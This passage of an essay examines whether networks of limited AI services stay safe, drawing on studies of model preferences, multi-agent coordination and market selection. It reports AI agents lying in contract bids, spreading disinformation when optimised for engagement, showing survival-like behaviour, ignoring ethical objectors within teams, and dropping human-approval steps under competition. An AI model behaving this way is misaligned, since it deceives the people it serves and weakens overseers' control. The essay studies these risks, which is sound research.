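The last row matters most for the orthogonality thesis. If shared text or shared aims explain the similarity, the link between capability and preferences comes from developers' choices, as it would with bounded services.

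Some evidence suggests that preferences can change without much change in capability. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another AI played Americans of various backgrounds. The Llama model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. So intelligence at that level doesn't fix a model's preferences, though a much more capable model might be harder to change. Greater size doesn't always bring agreement between models. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found almost no correlation between the preferences that models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters generated for things like travel destinations. The models produced these preferences for a task and may not hold them, so this is only weak evidence against *Utility Engineering*.

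### Services that share a model

All these experiments used general-purpose models, so they don't test a world of separately built services. A translation system of the kind Drexler described in 2019 couldn't answer a question about asteroids and kayaks. If a bounded service could answer, and cared only about its task, its utilities for everything outside that task should be about equal. The models in these studies showed nothing like that pattern when researchers asked them directly. But the results on effort suggest that a general model's opinions about the world may have no effect on how it translates a contract.

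The findings apply more directly to services that developers make from one foundation model. Trhlik and colleagues compared contexts much like different services, in which one model wrote a news article for one customer and a school essay for another. The model kept the same broad ranking in both jobs, though many details changed. Further training for each service could make the services' preferences differ more, as it did for the Llama model, but developers would have to do this deliberately and would have little reason to change preferences that seemed irrelevant to the product.

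Shared dispositions also make it more likely that every service has the same fault. Suppose each of ten services has a 1% chance of some harmful disposition. If developers built them independently, the chance that all ten have it is one in 10²⁰. If they all inherit it from one model, the chance is 1%. Adding more services built on that model would not lower this chance, and a service meant to check the others' work might miss the fault because it has it too.

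## Could many limited services together behave like one agent?

A group of AI services might pursue open-ended goals even if each service had bounded motivations. A company can pursue profit for decades although most of its staff have much smaller jobs, such as answering the phone or checking invoices. If AI services replaced the staff, each service could be as limited as Drexler hopes, and the company might still buy up its rivals and fight any attempt to close it.

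### Why a group need not have a single goal

Drexler rejects the common assumption that a set of very intelligent systems must amount to one very intelligent agent. He starts with individual services. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it is maximising the expected value of some utility function. A paperclip maximiser fits this description, but so do very modest systems. A system can't make inconsistent choices if it never acts, acts only once, or values all outcomes equally. A translation system can translate badly, but it can't violate the conditions. Being rational in this sense therefore doesn't imply wanting to change the world, however intelligent the system is.

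Drexler adds that a group of agents need not maximise anything as a group, even if each member does, since there is no standard way to combine their utilities. Suppose three services decide by majority vote how a company should ship its goods, and each ranks the options consistently by a single criterion.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Lorry | Train | Ship |
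| Emissions | Train | Ship | Lorry |
| Cost | Ship | Lorry | Train |

The speed and cost services prefer the lorry to the train, so the lorry wins that vote. The train beats the ship, because the speed and emissions services prefer it, and the ship beats the lorry, because the emissions and cost services prefer it. If the group were maximising a utility function U, we would need

U(lorry) > U(train) > U(ship) > U(lorry)

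which is impossible.

The example refutes the claim that a group of rational services must behave like one maximiser, but it doesn't show that groups rarely do. Suppose each service scores the options out of ten. The lorry gets 10 for speed, 2 for emissions and 6 for cost, the train gets 6, 10 and 4, and the ship gets 1, 7 and 10. A manager program that adds up the scores gives the train 20 and the others 18 each, so it always chooses the train. Adding this one simple program makes the group maximise the total score. Businesses will often want such a program, because a group that keeps cycling through the options is inconvenient.

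A cycle does not make the group safe, because whoever sets the order of the votes can make any of the three options win. If the group compares the lorry with the train and then the winner with the ship, the ship wins. If it compares the train with the ship and then the winner with the lorry, the lorry wins.

Drexler also points out that a client can consult one member of a group or its competitor, which isn't possible with a single agent. He thinks collusion is harder when services differ in training and aims, as in the bridge example, when there are many of them, and when a single defector can ruin the plan. These conditions are fairly easy to arrange with separately built systems, but harder when most services come from the same foundation model.

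### General ability without a general system

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) treat Drexler's picture as a safety problem in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They suggest that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork", spread across a network of agents that each lack it. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first agent sends the second to search for company filings, the third to extract the figures and the fourth to write code that analyses the trends, and then it combines the results.

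Some people expect customers to combine cheap, specialised AI services using software that picks the right one for each job, and shared standards for communication between agents make this easier. The services could suddenly start to behave like one agent, because a better coordinating program might combine skills already on the market. The combined system might even include people, if the AI agents set the objectives and hired humans for narrow manual jobs.

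This would be hard to notice because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups can do but no member can do alone, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

Whether such a network would be an agent is a separate question. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish groups that act as a unit, such as corporations, from markets, where prices coordinate people who each have their own aims. A corporation may have aims that differ from those of everyone in it. Drexler's argument about utility applies much better to markets than to corporations, because corporations have managers whose job is to make the parts work toward common aims.

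Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure the difference between a collection of agents and an integrated group. In his main experiments, ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical agents do badly at this, so they need to take different roles. If the target is 503 and all ten guess 50, the total of 500 is too low. If all ten then go up by one, the total of 510 is too high, and they can swing between the two for ever.

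One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group as a whole helps to predict its own future better than its members do separately:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error in a given round, Xₖ is agent k's guess, and I measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. A positive score means the whole carries information that the parts individually do not. A negative score is less conclusive, because agents that duplicate each other also lower the score.

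Groups with plain instructions showed some joint structure, but their guesses didn't complement each other well. Agents given personas differed from each other in stable ways. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, they became what he calls an integrated, goal-directed unit. So the same model can produce a loose collection or something close to a group agent, depending on a few lines of instructions. But the integrated groups still had a bounded goal, because the game ended when they hit the target, so a group can act as one agent without having an unlimited goal.

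### Tendencies that nobody intends

An economy of services might seek survival and resources even if no individual service did. Drexler accepts that the tendencies in Bostrom's list would appear across the whole system. He calls them tropisms, a word biologists use for the way a plant grows towards light.

| Tendency | How it arises from limited services |
|---|---|
| Survival | Owners keep software that is useful and causes no disruption, and scrap the rest |
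| Keeping goals intact | Security services protect other software from tampering, though its owners can still replace it |
| Greater intelligence | Many separate research projects each improve some part of AI |
| Better technology | Companies compete by paying for limited improvements to their products |
| More resources | Services that sell well earn the money to run more of them, and fraud can pay too |

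Drexler notes that the world economy already does all of this. He compares finding a "will" in these tendencies to attributing one to an ecosystem, which may be a helpful way to think but doesn't make the ecosystem an agent. He also thinks it is circular to argue that such a system would turn itself into a wilful agent to gain power, since it would already need a will to decide to do so.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that produced a small tropism. The researchers set up populations of 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a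 wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

| Market | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
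| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The pressure comes from the payments. With fines, an agent that is right a fraction p of the time earns an average of 100 − 500(1 − p) units per round, so it needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. When tokens are charged for, an agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units per round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. Writing less saves money, but Claude needs to write out its working to get these sums right, so accuracy also collapsed.

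No agent knew the payment rule, received any feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so Pilgrim and colleagues can rule out scheming. The population still moved in a consistent direction. The random-replacement runs are a useful check because rewording alone seemed to make the agents somewhat more careful, though with ten runs this could have been chance. The researchers chose a task in which they knew accuracy and length go together, so we can't infer from the result how often real markets will have side effects like this.

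### Is a tropism different from a will?

The main difference between a tropism and an agent with goals is foresight. A tropism responds to an obstacle only after the obstacle has started to bankrupt somebody. If Pilgrim and colleagues had changed the payments halfway through, none of their agents would have tried to stop them. An agent that wanted to keep its income might have seen the change coming and hidden its money or misled the researchers.

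In a real economy, this difference is less clear. Companies plan ahead, and a company that profits from AI services will lobby against a law that would shrink them. Many people can defend their own part of AI's growth even if nobody intends the overall growth. Some of the services may plan ahead too. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that language-model agents in a simulated landscape with patches of energy showed survival-like behaviour without being told to survive. If that happens outside simulations, an economy's tendency to preserve itself would come partly from the behaviour of the services themselves.

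Drexler himself says there is no sharp line between agents and non-agents, or between rational maximisers and reactive behaviour shaped by blind evolution. Evolution also produced powerful agents, including us, from much simpler ancestors. So it seems better to treat the difference between a tropism and a will as one of degree. The difference is large when no member of the system can foresee where it is heading, and shrinks as more members plan to keep the system going.

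An agent and a tropism can do the same harm to the people affected. A town can lose its water supply to data centres even if nobody planned it. The remedies differ, though. People can negotiate with an agent or switch it off, but it may deceive them or fight back. A tropism doesn't resist by itself, and changing the incentives behind it can redirect it. But it has no off switch, and with so many parties involved it may be impossible to say who is responsible.

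### When a team drops its members' limits

Dividing a job among several AIs can remove a limit that each of them would respect if it did the whole job alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with teams of them on the same 12 jobs. In ten jobs, the AI acted as a consultancy, for instance advising a regional bank on how to increase its profits. The other two were software projects: a news recommender and a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

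The teams did better than single agents for the business but worse on ethics. For the consultancy jobs, the researchers measured ethics against Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Single agents refused more often, but that explained only about a fifth of the gap.

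Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, mostly did the work without objecting. Some agents ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them. For the news recommender, one agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a reviewer that had itself built a more balanced system approved it.

This complicates Drexler's plan for designing a bridge, which relies on small jobs and on critics. However, the critics in his plan would have their own aims, whereas these reviewers were working with the others towards the same result. Better training also helped. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores fell from 0.483 to 0.045 for the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 for sepsis, though it didn't shrink for the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two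 of OpenAI's models, one of which scored badly even when working alone. So teams don't always behave worse than their members, but testing the members separately isn't enough to show whether a particular team will.

### Would competition favour intelligence itself?

Selection may push a population in a direction that nobody chose. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that over the long run this direction is towards intelligence, because intelligence helps an animal adapt to any environment, while a claw helps in only one kind. It also argues that a useful means becomes an end in itself. Its example is human curiosity, which began as an urge to explore the next valley and eventually led people to map radiation from the early universe.

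If the winners all valued capability for its own sake, as the essay's author expects, their motivations would converge in Arepo's sense, but not on human values. The author writes that a real superintelligence might be "dangerous, cold, and utterly indifferent" to whether we survive.

The obvious reply is that a system can use intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser could do science for a million years because science leads to more paperclips. The essay's answer is that preserving the concept of a paperclip as physics changes takes effort. But the essay doesn't estimate how much, and it could be tiny compared with everything else a superintelligence has to do.

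Competition doesn't always favour intelligence either. In the market that charged for tokens, competition made the agents much worse at arithmetic because careful work cost more than it earned. The author says he would reconsider if agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lost to agents with narrow targets in complex environments. An arithmetic market is too simple to meet that test, but the experiment shows that the outcome depends on what the market pays for.

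Several commenters thought the essay attacked a view few people hold. They said that people who worry about AI already stress how hard it is to preserve a goal as a system's understanding changes, and that even the strong orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition. They are right about the thesis, but the author's prediction about competition could still be true. One critic also said he sees a significant risk of a superintelligence with a worthless goal, so at least part of the disagreement is real.

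Another commenter doubted that a new understanding of the world often changes people's goals, since physics students don't change their taste in art when they learn quantum mechanics. Someone replied that losing a belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. Both examples seem fair, which suggests that the effect depends on whether the goal relied on the old belief.

The commenter who argued that simple agents might win, as ants do, gave as a further reason that programs can copy useful tricks from their competitors much more reliably than animals can through DNA. A small service could then take an improvement from a cleverer rival without being clever enough to invent it.

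Selection may also be too slow to matter. One critic said that it isn't always the main influence on goals, particularly over a limited time or when other powerful optimisers interfere. Suppose that systems with unlimited goals start as 1% of the market and that g is their monthly growth relative to limited ones. After t months, the ratio of unlimited to limited systems is

(1/99) × gᵗ

If the unlimited systems grow 2% faster each month, they take about 19 years to reach half of the market, compared with about two years if they grow 20% faster. In the slow case, developers and governments would have plenty of time to intervene.

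The author thinks the strongest objection is that a system with a stupid goal might win once and then prevent all further competition. He replies that the winner would still need great intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats. In the comments, he adds that the British Empire dominated its world and then weakened, and competition resumed among its parts. But these arguments show only that a winner has to stay intelligent, which a paperclip maximiser could do in order to keep making paperclips.

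### Which limits would competition wear away?

Honesty seems to be one of the first things lost when AI services compete. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Another AI played the client, choosing the winner from what the bidders said without being able to check their real abilities. According to an AI auditor, between 84% and 94% of single-round bids contained at least one falsehood, even when the models had no permission to deceive. The researchers then let the models reflect on a session and rewrite their strategies. When deception was explicitly allowed, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max went from winning 12% of contracts to winning 56%, and it lied more often. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they studied only one revision of each strategy, which isn't enough to show stability.

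In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern when they optimised models to win over audiences in simulations. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful.

Competition changed how these systems did their jobs, even though the jobs were limited. We should therefore expect competition to preserve a limit that saves money, such as leaving route planning out of a translator, for the reasons Drexler gives. We should expect it to weaken a limit that costs money when customers can't tell whether a service follows it, such as a requirement to be honest in a sales pitch or to pause for human approval.

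People can change which behaviour is profitable. Suppose that skipping human approval saves a company £2 a job, and that a regulator checks 1% of jobs and always spots the omission. A fine of more than £200 would make skipping approval unprofitable. Tomašev and colleagues propose building such incentives into the markets where agents trade. They would also keep those markets separate from the open internet and from real financial systems, and have people check what comes out. This could work as long as most trade goes through markets with such rules, but companies would have a reason to move to markets without them.

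Without rules of this kind, companies would probably keep selling services for limited tasks, because customers pay for particular results. They would drop the limits on side effects and the requirements for honesty and human control first.
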